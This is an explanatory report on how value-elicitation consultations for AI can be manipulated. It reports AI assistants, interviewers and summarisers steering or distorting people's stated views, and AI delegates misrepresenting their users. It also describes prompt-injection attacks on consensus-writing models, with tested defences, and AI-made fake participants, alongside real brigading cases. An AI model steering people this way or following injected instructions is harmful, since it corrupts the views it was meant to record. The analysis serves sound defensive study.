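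When people are asked to explain their answers, a good explanation is weak evidence that they hold the view, because participants in the choice-blindness experiments gave fluent reasons for choices they had not made. A campaign can also give people both the conclusion and the reasons for it. Wu suggests having labellers state their criteria before they choose, which would at least make it harder to invent reasons afterwards, but did not test this.

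### Separating learning from manipulation

Some of this movement may be desirable. A participant who learns that a clinic offers free counselling has good reason to change her answer about what the chatbot should mention. There is evidence that much of the movement comes from facts. *Just the Facts* (2026) studied AI conversations that reduce belief in conspiracy theories. An AI that supplied relevant facts and counterarguments, with no instruction to persuade, lowered belief by 11.6 points, about as much as one told to persuade. An AI told to avoid facts lowered it by 3.8 points.

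However, people also respond to claims that merely sound factual. In Hackenburg and colleagues' data, the number of checkable claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones, and participants seemed largely unable to tell when their partner was making things up. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI that argued for or against it. The AI could substantially raise or lower belief, and participants rated it as more informative when it argued for the conspiracy. Corrections afterwards reversed the false beliefs, and telling the AI to give only accurate information made it much worse at promoting conspiracy theories.

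Asking the same people repeatedly doesn't show which kind of change has occurred either. Some of Keswani and colleagues' participants relied on fewer of the patients' features as the sessions went on. They may have worked out what mattered to them or been tired. Keswani and colleagues conclude that pairwise choices don't contain enough information to tell which, and that researchers also need to ask people for their reasons.

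Costello and colleagues' use of corrections suggests a better design. Before asking the girl's question, organisers could randomly divide participants into three groups. The first gets no information, the second gets accurate material from both sides, and the third gets only the campaign's material. After recording everyone's answers, the organisers correct any false claims the third group saw, give it the material it missed, and ask again. If the campaign changed answers only by informing people, the third group should now answer like the second.

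Suppose 40 percent choose reply B with no information and 45 percent do so after seeing both sides. In the campaign group, 52 percent choose B at first and 49 percent after the corrections. The campaign moved opinion by 12 points. Five of those points match what balanced information would have produced, three disappeared after the corrections, and four remained as a distortion. To detect a four-point difference reliably, organisers would need about 2,400 people in each group, more than twice the size of the whole panel in Collective Constitutional AI.

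The design works best against false claims, which organisers can check. When a story is true but one-sided, someone still has to decide what the opposing material should say, and a campaigner would have good reason to try to influence that decision too.

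## AI interviewers and mediators as a route for manipulation

Language models can also change people's answers while collecting them. In most of the persuasion trials, the model had instructions to argue for a position. A model that asks questions, suggests wording or summarises an answer may have no such instructions and still favour some answers over others. Participants can also exploit the model by writing an answer that changes how the model treats other people's answers.

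### Suggestions that change the writer's mind

Much of the evidence on steering comes from studies of writing assistants. For *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users’ Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked more than 1,500 people to write a paragraph on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote with an AI assistant that the researchers had biased for or against social media. *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) reports that these people were twice as likely as those who wrote alone to write a paragraph agreeing with the assistant. They were also significantly more likely to say afterwards that they held the same opinion.

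Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* describes two newer experiments, published in March 2026, with more than 2,500 people. Participants wrote short essays on questions such as whether the death penalty should be illegal, while a biased AI offered to complete their sentences. If someone typed "In my view", it might add that the death penalty should be illegal because the US Constitution prohibits cruel and unusual punishment. Participants then rated their stance from 1 to 5. Those who saw suggestions ended up almost half a point closer to the AI's position than those who didn't, and the effect extended to people who accepted none of the suggestions. About three quarters of those who received suggestions called them reasonable and balanced. People remained susceptible even when the researchers added a disclaimer, like those on chatbots, that the AI could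 make mistakes.

*Reactive Writers* (2026) offers the explanation that suggestions appear just as the writer is deciding what to say, which draws attention to the AI's ideas and makes related ones feel natural to pursue. When writers put a suggestion into their own words, they attach its framing to their own experience. The study can't establish cause and effect, and its assistant was deliberately opinionated. But a participant who edits a values card drafted by GPT-4 is in a similar position, because they start from the model's version.

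A more specific warning may work better than a general disclaimer. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports an experiment in which 2,144 Americans talked to ChatGPT about an economic issue on which they disagreed with most economists. Some first read that its training data leaned towards the opposing party's sources, and such warnings made the model less persuasive. Organisers could hardly use such a warning, though, because participants who believed the interviewer favoured their opponents would have little reason to trust the consultation.

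### A neutral interviewer can still steer

The writing assistants had been deliberately biased, whereas organisers would normally tell an interviewing model to stay neutral. Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) tested something close to this neutral setup in *Deflecting the Value Compass*. They asked 200 US adults to advise people facing three real dilemmas and to fill in a standard questionnaire about their own values after each one. For the second dilemma, most participants first spent up to ten minutes discussing it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini as a "thinking partner". The models' instructions named no values and forbade them to recommend a decision. A control group instead read a fixed list of considerations drawn from the same three models.

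People who had talked to a model gave more weight to personal interests, relative to their ties and duties to others, than the control group did. The shift was 0.31 to 0.43 points on the questionnaire's scale, or 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations, and came mainly from values such as achievement and power. It had largely disappeared by the third dilemma, which nobody discussed with an AI. Participants' opinions of the model did not predict how much their answers shifted.

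Recruiting more people does not remove a shift that affects everyone in the same direction. In a consultation with 1,000 participants, a shift of 0.37 standard deviations is almost 12 times the sampling error of the group's average. Although the shift fades quickly, it still affects the results if the organisers record answers right after the interview.

The study doesn't show how large the effect would be on a specific question, such as what to tell the girl about abortion. Participants' advice did not become detectably more alike, so a change in stated priorities may not always alter a decision. No published trial seems to have isolated the effect of an AI interviewer's leading questions. Organisers could run one by randomly assigning half of the participants to an interviewer that asks slightly loaded follow-up questions, then correcting for the difference.

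Tests shouldn't rely on participants to report manipulation. In *AI Conversational Interviewing* (2026), respondents' average ratings of an AI interviewer's politeness, clarity and impartiality were above the midpoint of each scale. This suggests that people are comfortable with the format, but participants also called the biased writing suggestions balanced.

### Summaries that shift the meaning

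A model can also misstate an opinion after the participant has formed it. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) gave nine models from five families human-written arguments and posts on 13 contested topics. They told the models to draft or improve a post while preserving the original voice and meaning. Classifiers then scored each text's stance from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour).

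The models did not preserve the stance of people's posts. Google's Gemma 3, for example, moved posts on abortion, feminism and climate change towards approval and posts on atheism towards disapproval. The biases were largely similar across the five model families. The opinions a model expressed when asked did not reliably predict its biases. On atheism, for instance, the models expressed favourable opinions but tended to make other people's posts less favourable.

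To study the consequences, Tsirtsis and colleagues describe the model's effect on an opinion *x* as

$$f(x) = m\,x + (1-m)\,\nu$$

Here *ν* is the position the model treats as neutral, and *m* is the share of the original opinion that survives. Suppose a model summarises each participant's view on whether the chatbot should mention a pastor, with *m* = 0.9 and *ν* = 0.8. If the participants' average position is 0.48, slightly against, the average summary is 0.9 × 0.48 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.51, slightly in favour. The number of participants does not appear in the formula, so the result would be the same with a million people.

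The distortion grows if people read each other's summaries and adjust their views over several rounds. Suppose each person gives 20 percent weight to their original opinion and 80 percent to the average of everyone else's summaries. The average opinion then settles at 0.57, so people's real views have moved nearly three times as far as the first set of summaries did. Tsirtsis and colleagues found the same kind of amplification in simulations on real social networks.

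Someone who controls the model's instructions can choose the direction of its bias. When the researchers added a conservative viewpoint to the instructions, the bias in favour of abortion weakened and in some cases reversed. They also audited a feature on X in which the chatbot Grok explains posts. On abortion, Grok was more likely to supply context that agreed with a post if the post was pro-life than if it was pro-choice, and the researchers traced the difference to one guideline from X. An insider could therefore bias a consultation by changing a sentence in the summariser's instructions, without altering participants' answers.

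Summaries may also make strong opinions milder. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which extensive use of a language model led to nearly 70 percent more essays that stayed neutral on the question. In a separate test on older essays, models changed the meaning significantly even when they were instructed to edit only the grammar. If this happened in a consultation, a minority's firm objection could be counted as a mild reservation, and a bridging rule would overstate the agreement.

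### Instructions hidden in an answer

Participants can use prompt injection to make the model work against other participants. This works because a language model receives its instructions and the material it processes as one stream of text. Jairo Gudiño-Rosero's doctoral thesis, *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, tested this on group statements about British policy questions.

The opinions came from a 2023 experiment in which small groups answered questions such as whether Scotland should leave the UK. For 62 of these questions, a program replaced one person's opinion with an attack and asked a language model to write the group's consensus. Some attacks were instructions to ignore the task, and others were a fake finished answer followed by a new task. The attacks used five kinds of rhetoric: direct orders, claims that agreement was impossible, emotional appeals, false authority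 and invented statistics. The seven models came from Meta, Google, OpenAI, Alibaba, Mistral and two Swiss universities. All were small or inexpensive, so the strongest current models might resist better.

A classifier judged whether each statement supported the policy, opposed it or was ambiguous. The analysis covered 35,521 pairs of statements, each with one original statement and one produced under attack, in which the original had matched the group's majority.

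| Statement without an attack | Aim of the attack | Statements that moved to the attacker's side |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | Support the policy | 79.2% |
| Opposed | Support the policy | 58% |
| Ambiguous | Oppose the policy | 49.2% |
| Supportive | Oppose the policy | 35.3% |

Direct orders and claims that agreement was impossible worked best, while emotional appeals and invented statistics were less effective. The attacks apparently worked more by confusing the models about which text to treat as instructions than by persuading them with arguments. In nearly all models, attacks that suited right-wing unionist parties changed more statements than attacks that suited left-wing pro-independence parties. The same technique may therefore help one side of a debate more than the other.

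Part of the change would have happened anyway, because replacing one of five opinions can by itself shift a closely divided group, and a model may write a different statement each time it runs. The figures for ambiguous statements still show that the attacks mattered. When attackers opposed the policy, 49.2 percent of these statements became opposed, so at most 50.8 percent can have become supportive. When attackers supported it, 79.2 percent became supportive. The direction of the attack changed the share that became supportive by at least 28 percentage points.

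Gudiño-Rosero then added three defences to one of the models, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The first uses another model to detect attacks and replaces them with a note that an opinion has been deleted. The second converts each remaining opinion into a stance and a short list of reasons. The third trains the model to count the stances before it writes anything.

| Defences in place | Statements whose stance changed |
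|---|---|
| None | 57.9% |
| Detection | 47.7% |
| Detection and structured opinions | 41.6% |
| Detection, structured opinions and training to count | 20.2% |

The detector caught 99.3 percent of the attacks and flagged no genuine opinions, yet the share of changed statements fell by only ten points. The model had almost no attack text left to read, so most of the remaining changes must have had another cause, such as ordinary variation or the model's poor counting. The large improvement from training fits this explanation. So 57.9 percent overstates how often the attacks succeeded, and some of the gain from the defences comes from better counting.

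The full set of defences also changed the stance of about 15 percent of statements when nobody was attacking. The attackers did not adapt to the detector, but the thesis warns that people will study any published detector until they find a way around it. Converting opinions into lists of reasons adds another risk, because the model that writes the lists may introduce the biases that Tsirtsis and colleagues found.

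### Strategic answers in the Habermas Machine

The opinions in these tests came from research on the Habermas Machine, a system that Google DeepMind built to help small groups find common ground and named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. It has more structure than a single model that writes one summary. As its developers explain in *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?*, it works in five steps:

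1. Each member of the group writes a short opinion.
2. A language model drafts many possible group statements, for example 32.
3. A second model predicts from each member's opinion how that person would rank the drafts.
4. The Schulze method, which works from head-to-head majorities as ranked pairs does, combines the predicted rankings and selects the best drafts.
5. Members rank these drafts and criticise the winner. The system then writes revised statements, and the members rank those.

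This design probably limits prompt injection. A hostile answer can influence the drafts, but in the simulated election it should affect only its own author's predicted ranking. In a group of five, a draft that serves the attacker would still have to do well in the other four people's predicted rankings. The protection would fail if the attack spoiled every draft, since the election can only choose among those drafts. The thesis did not test this, because its models wrote a single statement without an election.

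Participants can also lie about their opinions, but if the system combines rankings, they gain nothing by exaggerating their dislike of a draft they already rank last. The developers note that adding up predicted scores instead could reward people who overstate their preferences, as averaging ratings does.

Members still have other ways to manipulate the process. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies when they rank the drafts they see, so an insincere ranking will sometimes get a member a better result. Members can also misstate their opinions to change which drafts the system writes. They may be most tempted to exaggerate in their critiques. The developers found that the system weighed majority and minority views in proportion after the first round, but gave minorities too much weight after processing the critiques. A member who is mostly satisfied with the statement could therefore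 gain influence by writing as a dissenter.

The developers acknowledge that the system assumes sincere input, and that some participants might learn to manipulate it with repeated use. In 2026 they called for red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. They want to know what a rational strategy would look like, how likely people are to use one, and whether the system can detect insincere answers or reward truthful ones. No one seems to have published a test of attacks on the complete system.

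They also propose a way to involve larger groups, which the thesis suggests could also limit the reach of attacks. A thousand people could sit at 100 virtual tables of ten, and the system would combine the tables' statements in stages. One attacker would then directly reach only one table. But 50 attackers could spread out to 50 tables, and if each changed their table's statement half the time, 5 percent of the participants would corrupt a quarter of the tables.

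### AI delegates

The Habermas Machine predicts people's rankings, but people still write their own opinions. Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) opened a public website, described in *HABERMOLT*, where AI agents deliberate for their users. An agent interviews its user and saves what it learns in a memory file. It regularly looks for new discussions and joins those it judges it can handle. In each one, it writes an opinion in the user's name, ranks the proposed group statements and may propose one itself. When the researchers analysed the site, it had 159 agents and 2,404 opinions.

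The agents' opinions resembled each other more than their users' views probably did. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, opinions that agents wrote from memory averaged 0.745 within a discussion. Those based on a fresh interview about the topic averaged 0.649, though there were only 33 of them. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same four words. Agents with longer memory files did not write more distinctive opinions. Low and colleagues suggest that the model's default view of a topic may be replacing the information it has about the user, which would steer the discussion even without an attacker.

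Users can correct their agents at any time, and a weekly email shows them a recent action that may misrepresent them. Of the 91 users whose agents on the site had submitted an opinion, only eight had revised one. A correction to the memory file affects only future discussions, so earlier opinions with the same mistake stay in place.

The way the site handles new statements could also help an attacker. When somebody adds a statement, the site places it in the middle of every existing agent's ranking until the agent updates it. Suppose 52 of 100 agents rank the current winner in the top half and 48 rank it in the bottom half. A new statement that nobody has evaluated would lose to it by only 52 to 48. If five more agents joined and ranked the new statement first, it would lead by 53 to 52. The data contained exactly one ranking per agent in each discussion, so these provisional placements may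 last.

If delegates also talk to each other, a few hostile ones can mislead the rest. In *Believed but Not Said*, Huang, Zou and colleagues (2026) had groups of ten agents discuss a factual question for 16 rounds and privately asked each honest agent for its answer after every round. Without an attacker, 0.6 percent of the honest agents ended up with a particular false answer. One attacker that kept repeating the false answer raised this to 44.8 percent, and three raised it to 60.5 percent. Having many honest agents in the group helped little, since on the same questions agents in the group of ten adopted the false answer 39.3 percent of the time, compared with 45.6 percent for a single agent facing one attacker.

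These agents had no user to represent and were discussing facts, so delegates with firm instructions about someone's values might resist manipulation better. But a claim about values has no correct answer that an agent could use to reject it.

### Comparing the safeguards

Fixed questions have the best experimental support as a protection against steering. In Rahman and colleagues' study, a conversation influenced people more than fixed text did, and they cite another experiment in which an interactive assistant changed attitudes more than the same suggestions shown as static text. *AI and Collective Decisions* (2026) describes a partly fixed format, in which an AI interviewer asked a set list of opening questions and then followed up for at most three turns. Outsiders can check such a list for bias, but not the follow-ups that the model improvises. Fixing the follow-ups too might lose little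 information, since Su and colleagues learned no more about people's choices from tailored follow-ups than from fixed ones. A fixed question can still be loaded, though organisers can test for this by trying two wordings on random halves of the participants. Fixed questions don't protect against biased summaries or prompt injection.

Using several models gives limited protection against bias, because averaging their output would leave the bias they share in place. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all moved people in the same direction, and the editing biases were similar across five families of models. On Habermolt, agents that users ran themselves, presumably on a wider range of models, were as similar to one another as the site's own agents were.

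Using several models helps against prompt injection only if each model usually resists it. Suppose three models write a statement independently and the organisers accept the stance that at least two of them share. An attack that succeeds against each model 20 percent of the time will succeed against at least two of them about 10 percent of the time, but one that succeeds against each model 58 percent of the time will succeed against at least two about 62 percent of the time. Real models probably fail on many of the same attacks, which would reduce the benefit further.

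Asking participants to approve their summaries can catch obvious errors and gives them some control over what the organisers record. But participants in Wu's experiment overlooked most of the reversed choices, and few Habermolt users corrected anything. Approval also can't show whether the interview changed a participant's opinion, because the summary would match what the person now thinks. Organisers could measure how well the check works by showing some participants a deliberately altered summary, counting how many object, and then restoring the correct one.

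Published transcripts let outsiders check for leading questions, compare summaries with what people said, and find answers that contain instructions. Of these safeguards, they would be the most useful for detecting prompt injection afterwards, at least when humans can read the attack. They are less informative about discussions between delegates. For example, when Huang, Zou and colleagues included three attackers, honest agents endorsed the false answer in 19.7 percent of their messages but gave it in private 51.6 percent of the time. Transcripts of interviews about abortion would also contain intimate details, such as the pregnancy scare that one participant in the moral graph study described, so organisers might have to let only auditors read them.

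Auditors who have the original answers can also test how much each one influenced a group statement. For a group of five, they could generate the statement several times from all the opinions, then several times with each opinion left out. If leaving out one answer changes the stance far more often than leaving out any other, auditors should read that answer closely. The test is least reliable in evenly divided groups, where removing any honest opinion can change the stance. The thesis found that these groups were also the easiest to attack.

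## Brigading and fake participants in real consultations

Most of the attacks described so far took place in simulations or experiments. Organised groups and fake participants have also disrupted real votes and public consultations. Few of the documented cases involve an algorithm, and none involves a chatbot. But the people who ran these votes and consultations faced the same problem as a developer who uses a public website to ask what an AI system should value.

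### The Hugo Awards slates

The Hugo Awards are annual prizes for science fiction and fantasy. Members of the World Science Fiction Convention, or Worldcon, nominate up to five works in each category, then choose among the finalists by instant runoff. In 2015, the five works with the most nominations became finalists. That year, two overlapping campaigns, the Sad Puppies and the Rabid Puppies, published lists of works, or slates, and urged their followers to nominate them. The campaigns' leaders complained that Hugo voters preferred literary or politically progressive works to popular ones.

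Members cast 2,122 valid nominating ballots for the 2015 Hugo Awards (The Hugo Awards, *2015 Hugo Awards*). *A Proportional Voting System for Awards Nominations Resistant to Voting Blocs* (Quinn and Schneier, 2016) reports that only a minority of voters supported the slates, but works on the slates initially took all five places in seven of 17 categories. In six other categories, every eligible work on the slates won a place.

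The figures for Best Novelette show how a minority could do this. Of the 1,044 people who nominated in that category, about 300 chose mostly slate works. The rest scattered their nominations so widely that only about 180 of them named any of the five most popular works outside the slates.

This brigading was public, because the leaders had posted the slates on their blogs. The supporters were real members of the convention. But Quinn and Schneier point out that a slate lets people nominate works they haven't read because they share the views of whoever compiled it. A church network could similarly send its members a list of principles to approve in a consultation on AI.

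The second round limited the damage. Members cast 5,950 final ballots, on which they could rank "No Award" above any finalist. No Award won five categories, as many as it had won in the previous half century. The only slate entry to win was the film *Guardians of the Galaxy*, which would almost certainly have been a finalist anyway. An AI consultation could copy this safeguard by letting a larger group reject any of the proposed principles, but that would not bring back principles that a slate had already pushed off the list.

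### A rule that discounts identical ballots

Quinn and Schneier helped design a new way to choose the finalists, called E Pluribus Hugo. It works as follows:

1. Each ballot carries one point, which it divides equally among the works on it that are still in the running.
2. The organisers find the two works with the fewest points.
3. They eliminate whichever of these two appears on fewer ballots.
4. They divide the points again and repeat the process until only the finalists remain.

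Suppose 100 people nominate principles for a chatbot and three will be selected. A group of 30 backs three religious principles, but two members don't nominate all three, so the principles appear on 30, 29 and 28 ballots. The other 70 people name one principle each, giving three other principles 25, 24 and 21 nominations. A plain count gives the group all three places. Under the new rule, the group's principles start with only about ten points each, so they face each other in the first two eliminations. The one that survives then has 30 points and is selected along with the principles that got 25 and 24 nominations.

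Quinn and Schneier tested the rule by adding ballots from simulated slate voters to the real ballots from 2014. Some simulated voters followed the slate exactly, while others behaved like the actual slate voters of 2015, who often included other works. The table shows what share of all voters the bloc needed.

| Places out of five | Exact slate, old rule | Exact slate, new rule | Realistic slate, old rule | Realistic slate, new rule |
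|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10.5% | 26% | 14% | 27.5% |
| 4 | 12.5% | 36.5% | 17% | 38% |
| 5 | 19% | 54% | 39% | 69.5% |

The improvement on the actual 2015 ballots was smaller. The new rule would have removed ten slate works across eight categories and left at least one non-slate work in every category that Quinn and Schneier could analyse. In Best Novelette, the slates would still have taken four of the five places, because everyone else's nominations were spread across so many works.

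Worldcon first used the rule in 2017, when it also raised the number of finalists to six. File 770's *Measuring the Rabid Puppies Effect on the 2017 Hugo Ballot* (2017) estimated that 80 to 90 people supported that year's slate. Of its 22 entries, 16 got enough nominations and 11 remained after the organisers ruled the others ineligible. None of the 11 won. This wasn't due to the rule alone, since the bloc was also much smaller than in 2015.

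The 2017 figures also show a weakness in the rule, which makes it harder for a small group to take every place but can make it easier for the group to take one. Vox Day, the organiser of the Rabid Puppies slate, became a finalist for Best Editor, Long Form with 83 nominations, while two editors with 118 and 101 did not. In a plain count of the same ballots, he would have come eighth. According to Worldcon 75's *2017 Hugo report #2* (2017), he finished with exactly 83 points, so every ballot that named him was by then giving him its whole point.

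Such a rule can also keep ordinary candidates off the ballot. From the Heart of Europe's *The effect of the new rules on the Hugo Awards* applied the rule to the 2014 nominations and found that one eventual winner would have missed the ballot if there had still been only five finalists, but would have made it with six.

### Fake voters in the 2024 Hugos

According to Locus' *Complete 2024 Hugo Voting* (2024), E Pluribus Hugo was still in use in 2024. The system covers only the nominations, and that year somebody attacked the final vote. The convention's organisers, Glasgow 2024 (2024), disqualified 377 of the 3,813 final ballots as fraudulent. One series of voters had surnames that were identical except for the first letter, which changed in alphabetical order. Another had names that were translations of consecutive numbers.

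The organisers removed these votes, many of which favoured the same finalist, and that finalist did not win. They had no evidence that the finalist knew about the fraud. Instant runoff, the counting method for the final vote, did best in Durand's tests of tactical voting, but it does not protect against a Sybil attack.

The organisers also received a confidential report that at least one person had paid for other people's memberships. According to the report, members got their money back after confirming that they had voted as the sponsor wished. Glasgow 2024 disqualified only votes it had positively identified as not coming from real people. If real members sold their votes, some of those votes may have stayed in the count.

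### The net neutrality comments

In 2017, the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) asked for comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality rules, which barred internet providers from blocking or slowing websites and from charging companies more for faster delivery. As Arbel (2021) reported for the Associated Press, the FCC received more than 22 million comments, and the New York Attorney General later found that nearly 18 million were fake.

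According to The Daily Beast's *The FCC Got 22 Million Comments on Net Neutrality*, about 8.5 million comments came from a secret campaign funded by the largest broadband companies. Another 7.7 million apparently came from a single college student in California who wanted to keep the net neutrality rules. The two attacks supported opposite sides, so they partly cancelled out in a simple count, but they left the FCC with about four million genuine comments among 22 million.

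The broadband companies had hired lead generators, firms that normally collect potential customers' details for marketers. Next TV's *New York AG Report Slams Broadband Net Neutrality Campaign* says that three of these firms agreed to pay $4.4 million. Spread over 8.5 million comments, this is about 52 cents each. The Attorney General's office found no evidence that the broadband companies directly knew about the fraud. An organisation that pays for a campaign can therefore fund a Sybil attack without ordering one.

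The FCC repealed the rules in December 2017. It did not have to follow the majority of comments, so the number of fake comments does not show that they changed its decision. BuzzFeed News' *A New Report Details A “Secret Campaign”* recounts that journalists exposed much of the scheme in 2019. The Attorney General published her findings in May 2021, more than three years after the repeal. If a developer had trained a chatbot on such comments, people could have been using it for years before anyone discovered the problem.

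### When fake participants pass for people

Farrell and Schneier argue in *Grassroots' Bot Campaigns are Coming* that investigators detected the net neutrality fraud because it was relatively crude, and warn that AI can produce large numbers of comments that seem genuine. The fake Hugo voters were also crude, but a language model can easily invent 377 plausible names and give each person a different reason for the same vote.

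Such participants would probably also get past the usual quality checks, as Westwood's AI survey agent did in 2025. Rothschild and colleagues objected that he had not shown such an agent getting into a commercial panel, but that objection doesn't apply to a consultation that anyone can join through a link. Commercial panels have to rely more on checking who their members are, because good answers are no longer evidence that a person wrote them.

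### Setting priorities for donated organs

The closest real case to value elicitation for an AI system comes from medicine. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets the rules for allocating donated organs in the US, has been replacing its priority tiers with a score for each patient, a weighted sum of factors such as medical urgency and distance from the donor. To help set the weights, the network asked people to compare the factors in pairs and rate how much more important one was than the other, from 1 to 9. This is the Analytic Hierarchy Process, the method that Strada and Kułakowski attacked in simulations.

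Anyone could take part online, but many participants worked at transplant hospitals. The figures come from *Continuous Distribution of Lungs Summer 2020 Prioritization Exercise* (Alcorn, 2020), *Continuous Distribution of Kidneys Winter 2022 Prioritization Exercise* (Larkin, 2022), and *Continuous Distribution of Hearts Update, Summer 2024* (Messick, 2024). The heart figure for patients includes caregivers.

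| Exercise | Participants | Hospital professionals | Patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lungs, 2020 | 196 | 44% | 31% |
| Kidneys, 2022 | 431 | 65% | 10% |
| Hearts, 2024 | 702 | 56% | 20% |

Participants' roles sometimes made a large difference to their priorities. In the lung exercise, staff of the organisations that collect organs gave the highest priority to patients who had once donated an organ. Every other group ranked past donation last or second to last.

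Larkin warns that the overall kidney results lean towards the views of hospital professionals, and so also presents a version in which six groups count equally. Equal weighting makes the smallest group an easy target. The general public made up 1 percent of participants, or about four people, but had as much weight as some 280 hospital professionals. Participants stated their own group when they signed up, so five fake accounts claiming to be members of the public could have outnumbered the real ones in a group that determined a sixth of the adjusted result.

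There is no sign that anybody did this. Anagnostides, Zilberstein and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning for Heart Transplant Allocation Policy Optimization Should Account for Incentives*, are concerned about real participants who answer strategically. They argue that small rural transplant centres benefit when organs can travel further, while urban centres benefit when organs stay nearby. Staff at either may therefore give answers that help their own hospital rather than the ones they think are fair. Patients and their families also have reason to exaggerate the importance of factors that would move them up the list.

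The paper has good evidence that centres respond to incentives in other ways. After a 2018 rule gave higher priority to patients on a certain kind of heart pump, the share of transplant patients who had used one beforehand rose from 7.0 to 24.9 percent. Anagnostides and colleagues also found that centres accepted more hearts in May, just after a deadline for reporting their results. They acknowledge that the increase could have other causes, and that some doctors may have had sound medical reasons for using the pumps.

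They present no data on whether centres answered the comparisons dishonestly, so that part of the argument is an inference from the centres' interests. The inference is plausible because people who adjust medical treatment to a scoring rule might also adjust their survey answers. But changing a patient's treatment gives that patient a definite benefit, while one person's answers among hundreds have little effect on the final weights, which an expert committee sets anyway.

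The heart results do not settle whether hospital professionals exaggerated their preferences. They gave distance a weight of 2.9 percent, and patients and caregivers gave it 3.6 percent. Messick does not separate small centres from large ones, so exaggerations in opposite directions could have cancelled out in the hospitals' average. Even a clear difference between centres would be hard to interpret, since a doctor who sees rural patients die waiting may sincerely believe that organs should travel further.

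The results give some evidence that self-interest did not lead patients to exaggerate the importance of priority for previous living donors. This factor got an overall weight of 14.1 percent, more than the committee had expected, and its members thought this reflected the many responses from patients and caregivers. But patients and hospital professionals gave it the same weight, 13.8 percent, and exaggeration should have made the patients' figure higher.

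A direct test would tell a randomly chosen half of the participants that their answers will influence the rules, and tell the other half that their answers are for research only. If small and large centres disagreed much more when their answers would influence the rules, this would suggest strategic misreporting.

Anagnostides and colleagues recommend asking people about goals and letting algorithms work out the weights. This may make it harder for people to calculate which answer helps their own hospital. But they warn that centres will favour whichever measure of success makes them look best, such as survival after one year instead of five, so people could answer strategically about the goals instead of the weights.

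The lung system has been in force since March 2023. According to SRTR, the registry that tracks US transplants, the heart system is on hold while the network deals with hospitals and organizations that collect organs bypassing the waiting-list order.

### Defences at the door

Organisers can try to keep attackers out, limit how much each participant can do, or reduce the influence of ballots that look alike. Each method stops a different attack and makes a consultation less open in some way.

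| Defence | Attack it makes harder | What can still get through | Cost in openness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity checks | One person with many accounts | Real people who follow a slate or sell their votes | Loses people who lack documents or want to stay anonymous |
| Invited random sample | Crowds that sign themselves up | Campaigns that persuade or bribe those invited | Nobody else can vote |
| Limit per person | One account that votes repeatedly | One person who opens new accounts | Enthusiasts can contribute less |
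| Discounting identical ballots | A slate that takes every place | A united group that takes one or more places | Honest people who agree with each other lose influence |

Identity checks would have stopped the student with 7.7 million comments, but not the Hugo slates, whose supporters were real. The checks may also discourage honest answers on a subject like abortion. Organisers can reduce this problem by having one organisation check identities and issue single-use codes, while another collects the answers without seeing any names. Participants would have to trust the two organisations not to compare records.

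A fee works partly like an identity check, because every extra account costs money. Worldcon charges for membership, but somebody still acquired hundreds of fake memberships in 2024. A higher fee would have deterred poorer fans before it deterred a determined sponsor.

A limit per person works only as well as the check that each participant is a different person. The Hugo rules already allowed each member only one ballot, and the attacker got around this with more members. Where a site recognises people by a browser cookie, as the basic version of Polis does, the limit mainly stops honest people from voting twice by accident.

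Random invitation offers the strongest protection against brigading. Suppose a campaign has 100,000 members in a country with 260 million adults. If one member in 100 follows a link to an open consultation with 1,000 other participants, campaign members make up half the participants. If the organisers instead invite people at random until 1,000 have agreed, they should expect fewer than one campaign member. Even if every campaign member accepts and only one in ten other people does, the campaign gets about four places. X's proposed filter for Community Notes applies the same principle by using ratings from randomly chosen users.

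The calculation assumes that the organisers draw names from the whole population, for example from a list of addresses. Commercial panels consist of people who chose to join, so an attacker can sign up in advance and wait for an invitation. A sample from such a panel may still look representative if it matches the population on age and sex. The moral graph study recruited this way.

The main drawback of a random sample is that it excludes people who care a great deal and might know something useful. One compromise is to let anybody propose principles but allow only invited people to vote on them. A campaign could still submit many near-copies of its proposal, but it could not vote them to the top.

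Discounting similar ballots keeps the vote open to everyone, which makes it attractive when organisers can't check identities. But it does not distinguish a slate from sincere agreement. If people from a religious minority independently support the same five principles, the rule divides their points just as it would for an organised campaign. Attackers with AI could also vary their ballots on unimportant questions, though this would gain them little under E Pluribus Hugo, because the method depends only on how each ballot's point is divided, not on whether two ballots match.

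### Attacks that leave no record

All the manipulation in these cases was either public or easy to recognise once somebody looked. The Puppies advertised their slates, and the fake Hugo voters had numbers for names. Well-hidden manipulation would go unreported, so we can infer little from the known cases about how often manipulation happens or how skilful it usually is.

The 377 disqualified Hugo ballots are a minimum count of the fake votes. There was no independent audit, and the organisers could not share the raw data because they had to keep the ballots confidential. Locus reported that the number of valid ballots rose from 1,674 the previous year to 3,436, so a few hundred extra votes would not have stood out in the total.

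Organisers can estimate how many fakes they missed by comparing the results of two separate checks, a method ecologists use to count animals. Suppose a check of payment records finds 200 fake accounts and a check of voting times finds 150, with 100 accounts on both lists. The second check caught half of the fakes the first one found. If the checks are independent, it probably caught about half of all fakes, so there are about 300 in total. The two lists together contain 250 accounts, so both checks missed about 50 fakes.

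In practice, the two checks are seldom independent, because an attacker who hides well from one will often hide well from the other. The true number would then be higher than the estimate. This method also can't detect real people who sold their votes or followed instructions, since their accounts are genuine.
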